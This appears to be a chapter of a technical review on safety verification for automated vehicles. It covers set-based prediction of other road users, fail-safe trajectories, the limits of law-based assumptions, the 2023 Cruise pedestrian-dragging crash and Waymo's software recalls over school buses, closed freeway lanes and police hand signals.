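Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, 2020) criticise RSS because other road users may not follow the common-sense rules it assumes. Their standard, legal safety, requires the car to avoid a collision whatever other road users do, as long as they obey traffic law. The paper takes the law from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which is the basis for traffic rules in 78 countries.

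Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, explains why the law is a useful limit on the movements a car should allow for in other road users. A car that allowed for every physically possible movement could never pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, while one that predicted only the most likely movements would be unprepared for an unlikely one. Lawful behaviour lies between the two, and it still includes an emergency stop for no apparent reason.

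Set-based prediction calculates the region that each road user could occupy at each future moment:

1. The software starts with every position and speed consistent with the sensor readings and their known errors.
2. It works out everywhere the road user could get to within limits on speed and acceleration. This is the road user's reachable set.
3. It removes the places that could be reached only by breaking a traffic rule. Drivers, for instance, must not reverse, leave the road or change into an oncoming lane.

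Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s in a 50 km/h zone and can accelerate or brake at 8 m/s². After one second it may be 6 to 13 m further on. After three seconds the range is 6 to 41 m, because the driver may have stopped or accelerated to the speed limit. Without the speed limit, the range would extend to 66 m.

Because the software starts with everything physically possible and then removes what is illegal, a traffic rule that the programmers forgot makes the car more cautious, not less safe. The method can also include lawbreaking that designers consider common, such as driving slightly over the speed limit. Koschi adds phantom road users wherever someone relevant to safety could be out of sight.

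### No new plan without a way out

The car's planner proposes a trajectory several seconds long. The software usually cannot prove the whole plan safe, because the regions that other road users might occupy grow so quickly. Pek and colleagues therefore verify only the first part of the plan and require a fail-safe trajectory to follow it. The fail-safe trajectory branches off the plan, avoids every predicted region and ends at a standstill where stopping is allowed. The car may begin the new plan only if the software has verified both the first part and the fail-safe trajectory before the plan is due to start.

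If a new plan has not passed verification, the car continues with the last one that did, including the fail-safe trajectory at its end. That trajectory is still safe as long as other road users obey the law, because the earlier prediction covered everything they could lawfully do. The car starts parked, which is safe, and every later cycle leaves it with a verified path to a stop. This is the same induction as in the Simplex architecture, except that the software computes a new backup manoeuvre for each situation.

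To find the fail-safe trajectory, the software computes the car's reachable set and removes every position that another road user might occupy, which leaves the drivable area. It then searches backwards through this area from the permitted stopping places to find a corridor that leads to one of them. It optimises the car's speed along the corridor first, then its steering. Designers have to mark the places where the car may not stop, such as the middle of a junction, because stopping there can be dangerous.

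The guarantee requires an accurate map, measurement errors within the stated limits, and a list of every relevant road user. The published proof does not cover disturbances in the car's own control and relies on a separate method to handle them.

### Three traffic scenarios

Pek and colleagues recorded real traffic with a BMW 7 Series and applied the method to the recordings afterwards. The software checked a new plan every 600 milliseconds, and each check took 177 milliseconds on average.

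In the first scenario, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For about three seconds, the software could not rule out a collision with an oncoming vehicle if the car waited in the junction for a cyclist to pass, so it rejected the planner's proposals and stopped the car before the junction. Once the cyclist had passed, the software found that the car could clear the junction before oncoming traffic could reach it, and allowed the turn.

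In the second, a pedestrian looking at his phone walked off the pavement into the road in front of the car. The software rejected three plans in a row, and the fail-safe trajectory slowed the car until he had crossed. The standard rules let the prediction assume that someone walking along the pavement will not cross in front of traffic. The fail-safe response worked only because Pek and colleagues had switched this rule off for the man with the phone, so the car already had a plan that kept it behind him. They suggest doing the same for all pedestrians near a school.

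In the third scenario, the automated car changed lanes in front of faster traffic. At first, a car approaching from behind could lawfully have accelerated into the gap, so the fail-safe trajectory was to swerve back to the original lane. By 1.2 s the gap was large enough, and the automated car completed the lane change without any intervention.

Pek and colleagues repeated the first two scenarios with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users. The software kept the car safe with all three, which is direct evidence that the guarantee does not depend on the planner. The planner that ignored traffic gave a rougher ride, with braking of up to 6 m/s² before the junction. In the pedestrian scenario the software had to correct it constantly, but the car's average speed was 5 per cent higher than with an ordinary planner.

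The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020) quotes project leader Matthias Althoff as concluding from the simulations that the safety module does not reduce driving performance. Three short scenarios are weak evidence for that. They show that the method can handle tight situations without freezing, but not how often it would stop a car unnecessarily in a month of city driving. The people in a recording also cannot react when the simulated car does something different. Speed was another obstacle. Pek writes that existing online verification was too slow for planners that update 20 times a second or more, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds for each check.

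### When other people break the rules

The method detects when road users do something the prediction had excluded. If a driver changes lanes illegally, the software drops the assumption that this driver will not do so and looks for a new fail-safe trajectory. It may not find one, because the old trajectory relied on that assumption. If it finds none, the car continues on the old trajectory, which is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

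One of the papers in Koschi's thesis presents a way to find the parts of a manoeuvre where it would matter most if other road users broke the assumptions. A car overtaking on a two-lane road passes a point after which it can no longer drop back, and later a point from which it is certain to get back into its lane. Between the two, its safety depends on oncoming drivers doing what the prediction assumed. The planner can compare several ways of overtaking and prefer the one where this stretch is shortest. If it finds a manoeuvre with no such stretch, the car can reach a safe state at every point, even if others break the assumptions.

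How often drivers break the rules can be measured. RSS lets a car assume that the driver ahead keeps a safe distance from hidden traffic, and Pek and colleagues let it assume that the driver behind does so too. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) tested a safe-distance rule on 14.3 million data points from the Waymo Open Motion dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Just over half of drivers kept to the rule strictly. On a scale where 1 is full compliance, the average was 0.87 and nearly 80 per cent scored at least 0.75, so most violations were small. (Some of the worst scores came from errors in the data, such as vehicles that appeared to overlap.)

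Both methods therefore use a legal assumption that nearly half of drivers violate to some degree. Most of the time nothing happens, because a short gap is harmless until somebody brakes hard. But the guarantee is meant for hard braking, and that is when a prediction that excludes tailgaters is wrong about them. This objection doesn't apply to every bound. A car's tyres limit how hard it can brake, and a careless driver can't exceed that limit.

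### The cost of cautious bounds

Designers could avoid false assumptions by choosing more pessimistic numbers. In the following-distance example, assuming the front car may stop instantly raises the gap from 40 m to 65 m. With cars 5 m long at 20 m/s, a lane would then carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590. Other drivers would also move into the larger gaps, making the situation dangerous again each time.

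Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the parameter values, since these determine what drivers may expect of each other. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as a balance between safety and usefulness that can be adjusted to local expectations. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to human-driven cars by having the car brake early and gently, and presents this as compatible with normal traffic flow. Its formal guarantee again holds only when everyone complies.

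In online verification, the software must predict what other road users might do until the car can stop, so gentler emergency braking requires a longer prediction. A car travelling at 14 m/s stops in 1.75 s if it brakes at 8 m/s², but takes 3.5 s at a more comfortable 4 m/s². Over the longer period, the region that the car in the earlier example might occupy grows from 6–23 m to 6–48 m. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) notes that gentle fail-safe manoeuvres can therefore make a car drive too timidly, and uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

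Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles*, accepts a similar drawback for planners that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A guarantee that holds in every case makes the car wait in some situations where a guarantee that allows a small probability of collision would let it go. Krasowski still prefers online to offline verification for these planners, because checking a trained planner in advance would require listing every traffic situation it could meet and repeating the check after every update.

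### Newer versions

Later systems keep the central rule of online verification but apply it to different kinds of decision-making. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions, and the software checks them against set-based predictions and keeps a fail-safe solution ready. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) divides driving into separate behaviours and requires each to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its plan. The hill-crest planner of Nyberg and colleagues also uses traffic rules to limit its predictions, so its plans could be unsafe if a hidden driver breaks those rules.

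Other work on RSS adds rules for more situations. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) notes that engineers must derive a separate rule for each driving scenario, and uses a formal logic to keep the proofs manageable. It also describes goal-aware RSS, an extension for proving that the car will reach a goal, such as stopping at a chosen place on the hard shoulder, without collisions on the way. Plain RSS doesn't require the car to reach a goal, so a car can satisfy it by braking to a halt in its lane.

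*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving software that runs outside the vehicle, where the connection delay adds to the response time. In the following-distance example, an extra delay of 0.2 s would increase the required gap from 40 m to 47 m. A car following at 40 m would already be too close if it learned of the delay only after it happened.

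### A standard for assumptions

The IEEE standard 2846-2022 lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving must consider. These assumptions concern movement, such as how fast others may travel or how hard they may brake. According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the list is explicitly a minimum, which regulators or manufacturers are expected to refine. For example, the standard does not specify how the assumptions should change with the operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is meant to drive.

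Manufacturers can take the numbers from recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applies the standard's method to an existing dataset. The resulting numbers are better founded than guesses, but they describe the people in the recordings. A bound that nobody exceeded there may be exceeded in another city, or in the same city after electric scooters arrive.

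The standard also sets no test for compliance and does not specify how the automated car itself should behave. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that the standard therefore does not guarantee that two compliant vehicles will be safe together. Suppose one manufacturer assumes that cars ahead never brake harder than 6 m/s², and another builds cars that brake at 8 m/s². With the other figures from the following-distance example, the first manufacturer's car would keep a gap of 32 m when it needed 40 m, and could hit the second's at about 8 m/s, even though each car would be safe under its own manufacturer's assumptions. The paper proposes testing each vehicle separately against a common set of reference situations, and works out which vehicles such a test may accept if all the accepted vehicles are to be safe together.

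## The Cruise crash of 2023: a pullover that caused harm

The proof behind fail-safe trajectories treats a car as safe once it has stopped in a permitted place. Robotaxis have similar fallbacks that stop the car or pull it over when something goes wrong. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and stopped with her underneath it. Its fallback then tried to pull the car over, which dragged her about 20 feet.

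### The crash

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events in the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise filed both with California's utilities regulator, with many technical passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show the company in the best possible light.

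The empty taxi waited at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light changed, both cars accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman began to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the taxi's contact with her | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
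| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking and a slight turn to the right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
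| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | It registers a fault and begins to stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent calculates that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian only by commanding the brakes as soon as she landed in its lane, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman gives more weight to the seconds before she landed there. The taxi more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower taxi would have had more time to react.

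The dragging is easier to judge because the taxi had already stopped. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### How the error passed from one component to the next

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. The trouble came from components that relied on earlier components' conclusions without checking them.

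The failure began with prediction. The software tracked the woman and the Nissan accurately, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked these paths only for conflicts with the taxi, not with each other, so the planner continued as if the lane ahead would stay clear.

After the Nissan hit her, the detection software recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently. When the taxi hit her, the software registered only "occupied space" in front of it. Cruise had designed the software to treat any unidentified object as a possible pedestrian, so the taxi still braked. Exponent concludes that the failure to recognise her did not contribute to the pullover.

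The collision detector correctly registered an impact. It used the pedestrian's tracked position just before contact to work out which part of the taxi had been hit. At that point she was so close to the taxi that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The detector placed her beside the taxi and reported a side collision.

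Because of that report of a side collision, the software tried to stop the taxi in the outermost lane. This was a milder response than the one for a frontal collision with a possible pedestrian, in which the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for a stopping place further on. With a correct map, the taxi would probably have stayed still despite the wrong collision report.

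The motion controller then carried out the pullover as if nothing were under the taxi. A wheel slipped against the woman's body, and the software misdiagnosed the mismatch in wheel speeds as a failed sensor, according to Luu's notes on the law firm's report. This error stopped the taxi, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. One of the taxi's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them.

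The pullover was a reasonable response to the collision that the software had reported. If another car scrapes the side of a taxi, moving out of traffic lowers the risk of a second crash. The manoeuvre can be written as a contract: it leaves the taxi in a safer place, on the assumption that the impact was at the side and nobody is underneath. No component checked that assumption before the taxi moved.

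### Does a safe backup action always exist?

Runtime assurance requires that a safe backup action exist and that the monitor be able to select it using the information available to the system. In this crash, staying still was a suitable action. It would have prevented the dragging, though not the injuries the woman already had. The software failed to select it because it relied on a single estimate of where she was.

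The gate that Wan and colleagues designed for AI planners would have blocked the pullover, because it certifies only actions that are viable in every state consistent with the sensor data. The taxi had just hit something that might have been a pedestrian, so those states included one with a person under the car. Cruise's designers had been equally cautious about what the object was, but not about where it was.

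Such a gate would still need a model in which people can end up under the car. As Koopman recommends, it would also have to account for vulnerable road users the car has lost track of.

The crash refutes an assumption common to formal safety proofs, that the system can always fall back on an action already known to be safe. It does not refute a particular theorem, because Cruise had published no formal proof that covered this manoeuvre. The proofs for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and online verification do not establish what a car should do after someone else causes a collision.

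### The minimal risk condition

The pullover was meant to bring the taxi to a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of "a collision or other loss" when a trip cannot continue. Koopman points out that SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the levels of driving automation, does not require the risk to be the lowest possible, despite the word "minimal", and that it places safety outside its scope. A taxi parked at the kerb with someone trapped underneath could satisfy that definition.

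In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) argues that pulling over does not always minimise risk. After a crash, the car may have damaged sensors and poor information about its surroundings. Koopman says it should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it, before it moves.

The term "minimal risk condition" has another weakness, which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes in a proposal to revise it. J3016 lets the condition vary with whatever has failed in the driving system. If it means the best stop the damaged system can make, every system that stops achieves it by definition. The proposal separates the *attainable* condition from the *expected* one, which depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle but not on faults in the driving system. Suppose a car hits a deer and loses the sensors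 it needs to see whether the way to the hard shoulder is clear. It should stop in its lane, because that is the best it can attain. But the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed, even though it made the right choice.

Cruise's taxi was in a similar position. It had no information about what was underneath it, so the best it could safely do was stay put. Instead, it tried to reach a better stopping place.

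### The recall

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the taxi would have remained stationary on 2 October with an updated collision detector. The filing does not explain how the new version distinguishes such cases from ones in which the taxi should still pull over.

Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car but not for a large fleet. A thousand taxis each driving 100 miles a day would cover 10 million miles in 100 days and 100 million in less than three years.

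There is little evidence of how the remedy would have worked in driverless service. Cruise paused its driverless fleet in October 2023. By the time the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025, the company had ceased operations and none of its driving software was on public roads (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

### When staying still is dangerous

Remaining stationary also rests on the assumption that everyone else can cope with a stopped car. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of cases in which they could not. San Francisco's transport agency reported that robotaxis had blocked buses, light rail and streetcars. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the city's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin, a driverless car reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a shooting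 in which three people died. Koopman suspects that criticism of blocked lanes led Cruise to program such a prompt pullover, although the law firm's report gives no reason for it beyond reaching a minimal risk condition.

After a collision, the car should move only if that is less risky than staying put. If dragging someone and being hit while stationary would do equal harm, the car should stay put when the chance that someone is underneath exceeds the chance that waiting will cause another crash. After it hits what may be a pedestrian on a lit city street, waiting a minute for a human to check is clearly better. If it has only scraped a bollard and is blocking a fire engine, it should probably move.

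There may be no safe choice when a car is on railway tracks with someone trapped under it. A train travelling at 25 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs more than 300 m to stop. If the train is closer than that, moving the car will drag the person, and staying will leave them in the train's path. Kröger and Brettin (2026) recognise in *Automated vehicles* that a remote operator may have to choose between two unacceptable options of this kind.

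They suggest restricting the operational design domain to places where the car could stop with acceptable risk, even if it can drive elsewhere. For a level crossing, this might mean entering only when there is room to stop on the far side. Like an invariant set, the rule keeps a safe action available as long as the car behaves as modelled. But a breakdown or a collision can still stop the car on the tracks. Designers can make such cases rare, but they cannot prove that a safe action will always exist unless they also assume that nothing will immobilise the car somewhere unsafe.

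### Fitting the backup action to the situation

Cruise already had more than one fallback. Its software ranked malfunctions in five levels by how well the car could still drive. A car with a tolerable fault could finish its trip and return to the depot, while one with a more serious fault would pull over. A car that had lost part of its main driving system would slow gradually and avoid places such as intersections, and one that had lost all of it would stop quickly in its lane. The ranking was based on the car's condition, but pulling over on 2 October was dangerous because a pedestrian was trapped under the car.

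Other proposals take the vehicle's surroundings into account. An ISO standard (2024) distinguishes stops in the traffic lane from stops on the shoulder and sets out principles for choosing between them. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre chosen without analysing the environment should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. That is sensible, but a better rule for choosing a manoeuvre would not have helped Cruise's taxi given the same false collision report.

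Koopman proposes that the car wait briefly for a remote operator before it moves. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the pullover was already under way. After the Waymo crash in Santa Monica in 2026, the taxi stopped in its lane. The NTSB reports that a remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the taxi to the kerb.

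Human confirmation also has weaknesses. Kröger and Brettin note that the operator depends mainly on the stranded car's sensors, and that the connection could drop halfway through a move and leave the car somewhere worse. The operator may also suddenly have to make a difficult decision after hours of monotony.

Regulations require some of this caution, but their wording leaves a gap. According to a summary of the EU's rules by the French transport ministry's DGITM (2022), an automated vehicle must be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre after a crash and may resume operation only after an operator approves. The pullover was Cruise's minimal risk manoeuvre, so a rule about resuming operation might not have prevented it. UN Regulation 157, in the text published by Lexploria, requires a vehicle to come to a standstill after a detectable collision, which the taxi did for about a twentieth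 of a second before pulling over.

A rule written for this crash would forbid the car from moving after a possible collision with a person until a human had checked the scene. It would need exceptions, such as when a train is approaching or the car is blocking a fire engine, and someone would have to recognise when an exception applied. Tandon and colleagues therefore want cars to understand instructions from police and fire crews, who can often see what the car cannot. In San Francisco, the rescuers had to use the taxi's voice link to ask staff in Arizona to keep the taxi still while they freed the woman.

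## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026: situations the software mishandled

Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the US, recalled its software in November 2026 because its cars did not reliably stay stopped when a police officer told them to. Earlier recalls addressed cars that drove past stopped school buses and into freeway construction zones. Waymo owns the affected cars and updates them itself, so it carries out these recalls by installing new software or limiting where the cars drive, without sending them to a workshop.

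| Recall filed | Problem | Vehicles | Reported events | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving on while a school bus still had its stop arm out | 3,067 | 12 citations | None |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | None |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries | None |
| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for an officer's hand signals | 4,488 | 1 collision | One |

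Press reports give either 4,488 or 3,871 as the number of vehicles covered by the November recalls. The 3,871 figure belongs to the June recall and appears in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and in NHTSA's letter acknowledging that filing. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for November. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the November recalls also cover the sixth.

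### Stopped school buses

When a US school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Traffic must stay stopped until the driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a conflict between two features. The software had long included a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car to clear the road. The older feature had not caused this problem before it began using the new predictions.

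Waymo's monitoring found the first known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and continued past a school bus's extended stop arm. Police and school districts issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October after media reports. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

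Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed software that prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. But CBT News's *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district recorded another violation on 1 December.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix of 17 November 2025, though the agency keeps the total confidential. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. The fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix, while later incidents had almost a year to accumulate, so the rate may have fallen. Still, a complete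 fix would have left hardly any incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo's filing attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries.

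Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began to resume it on 25 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. But eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that on 6 November Waymo released an update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones.

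The day after that, a Waymo tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo halted freeway trips across the country on 18 November and filed the recall the next day. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still developing a permanent remedy.

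### An officer's hand signals

The second recall filed on 19 November followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the Waymo followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The article includes no information about injuries. On 6 November, Waymo completed an update meant to improve how its cars respond to manual commands.

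An officer's instruction to stop still applies when a passing lorry blocks the car's view of the officer. Software that uses only the current view of the scene can lose the instruction when this happens, so it needs to store the last command and have a rule for when that command expires.

### The road was clear, but the car wasn't allowed to use it

These failures have little to do with stopping distance. With the braking figures used earlier (a 0.5-second delay, then braking at 8 m/s²), a car passing a school bus at 5 mph can stop within about 1.4 m. A car travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s) needs 67 m, so it passes every stopping-distance check when it enters a closed lane that is empty for the next 200 m.

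A cone, a school bus's stop arm or an officer's hand signal had made a clear stretch of road off limits. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan argues that driving is social behaviour as well as a matter of written rules. Hogan had never heard of a rolling roadblock before encountering one in California, but stayed behind the swerving police car because its purpose seemed obvious.

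By contrast, an older recall, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered 1,212 vehicles and concerned low-speed collisions with objects such as chains and gates. A chain across a driveway is hard to see, but a car that detects this obstacle needs no further interpretation to determine that it should stop.

### Would a verified collision-avoidance layer have helped?

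Suppose each car had carried a verified layer like those built on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) or online verification. At the school bus, the layer would have detected a clear path and let the car move. If it had been designed to account for a hidden child who might step out from in front of the bus, the car would have passed slowly enough to stop. That would protect the child better, but passing the bus would still be illegal.

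A verified traffic rule would have helped more. The rule "Do not move while the stop arm is out" is easy to write, and according to Waymo the affected cars were already stopping for the bus when other software moved them on. A monitor with that rule could have blocked the move if it could detect the arm and the lights. Even this simple rule must be worded carefully, because NHTSA's definition of the violation also covers passing a bus that has only begun to extend its arm.

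The same remedy would have failed in Phoenix. The cars there did not recognise the closure signs, so a monitor relying on the same perception could not have enforced the closures. In the Bay Area, a collision-avoidance layer might even have made the error more likely. If the cars drove between the cones to avoid some other hazard, as Waymo's filing suggests, a layer that put avoiding collisions above everything else would not have stopped them. It would have braked for a worker in the lane if it detected the worker in time.

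The hand-signal case is the most likely candidate, since it ended in a collision. A layer that detected a vehicle already crossing the car's path would have braked if there was room. But RSS allows the assumption that others will yield to a car with priority while they still can. An officer can reverse that priority by waving cross traffic through a red light. If the layer uses the traffic light to determine priority, it will be set to proceed as if the other driver will yield, when that driver is following the officer and expects the Waymo to wait.

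### Limiting where the cars drive

A company can also keep a car away from situations its software handles badly by narrowing the car's operational design domain, the road types, speeds, weather and hours in which it is meant to drive. The software stays the same, but the car can meet fewer kinds of situations, which makes its environment less open.

Waymo used this method when it kept its cars off all freeways because of eleven closed-lane incidents. The restriction is broad because the car has to be able to recognise where it applies. A rule against entering only closed freeway lanes would require the car to detect closures, which it did unreliably. Excluding all freeways requires only a map and an accurate position, and the route planner can apply the rule before the trip begins.

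The same substitution appears in other cases. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could slow down and then drive into standing water, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where the cars operate, since a forecast is easier to check than the depth of standing water. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving when children are picked up and dropped off, a limit that a clock could enforce even if the cars never learned to recognise a school bus's stop arm. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply.

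Limits on road type can still fail if the map is out of date or, as Hogan points out, if police direct a car along a detour that leads onto a freeway. Limits on conditions that change during a trip are harder to enforce. If exits are 3 km apart, a car travelling at 29 m/s cannot leave the freeway for more than 100 seconds after passing one, so it needs advance warning of a closure. Waymo's June remedy included better identification of planned construction zones, but police roadblocks have no published schedule. A car that ends up outside its domain anyway has to seek a minimal risk condition in fast traffic.

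Leaving freeways also shifts more driving to local streets, which have more pedestrians, school buses and officers directing traffic. The limit does not address the other two failures, but it reduces the harm a mistake can cause, because a car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy of one at 25 mph.

### The case for evidence over proof

Waymo defends its cars by citing their driving record. Rivers reports that in September 2026 the company said its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, cited "twelve times fewer" injury crashes involving pedestrians, which is a reduction of about 92 per cent.

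A million miles of city driving include tailgaters, fallen mattresses and badly placed cones whether or not an engineer modeled them, so a driving record can cover situations that a proof leaves out. Crash rates also measure harm directly, whereas a proof shows only that the system meets its specification. If robotaxis crash far less often than human drivers, keeping them off the road until someone proves them safe would result in more injuries.

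Such a comparison divides the number of crashes by the miles driven and compares this rate with a benchmark for human drivers. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the fleet's mileage and the robotaxis had 2, a reduction of 95 per cent. Chance can greatly affect such a small count, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number of crashes runs from about 0.2 to 7.2. The true reduction could therefore be from 82 to over 99 per cent, and even the lower figure would be a large improvement.

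The human benchmark is more open to doubt than the arithmetic. Waymo's cars have to be compared with human drivers on similar roads, at similar hours and in similar weather. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so the mix of roads alone can shift the result. Police records also miss many minor human crashes. Waymo has an interest in the result, so it is important that outsiders can repeat the calculation. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the US average, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower.

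Crash statistics can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, supported by evidence such as tests, simulations, engineering analysis and driving records. The argument has to be updated as cars gain experience on the road. Waymo's recall filings describe part of this process. In October 2025, engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often. An internal committee ordered an early fix, and Waymo's safety board then looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally before deciding on a recall. This process can find faults that nobody predicted, but usually only after they have appeared on public roads.

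It also has to find the right fix. The construction-zone entries recurred after the April changes, the June software and the November update. Each recurrence was evidence that the previous argument for resuming or continuing freeway driving was wrong, or at least incomplete.

### What a good average leaves out

The crash rate could not have revealed most of these failures, because the 12 school-bus citations and 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones led to no collisions. The same mistakes might still cause crashes later.

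Past miles are also weaker evidence about new software. The school-bus fault appeared with a single release, so driving on the previous version could not have revealed it. A company can replay old situations in simulation before it releases an update, but that tests only the situations it has kept and recognised as important.

A fleet's mistakes also tend to happen at the same time. Seven cars entered the closed lane in the Bay Area on the same day. Robotaxis running the same software can all misread the same cones, whereas human drivers make mistakes for many different reasons. An average over mostly ordinary driving can therefore understate how much goes wrong on the day something unusual happens.

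For a rare situation, the number of encounters matters more than the number of miles. If a car encounters a rolling roadblock once every million miles, a fleet that has driven 100 million miles has encountered about 100 of them. If none led to a crash, the chance of a crash at the next one could be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The record sets no limit on the chance of a crash in a situation the fleet has never encountered.

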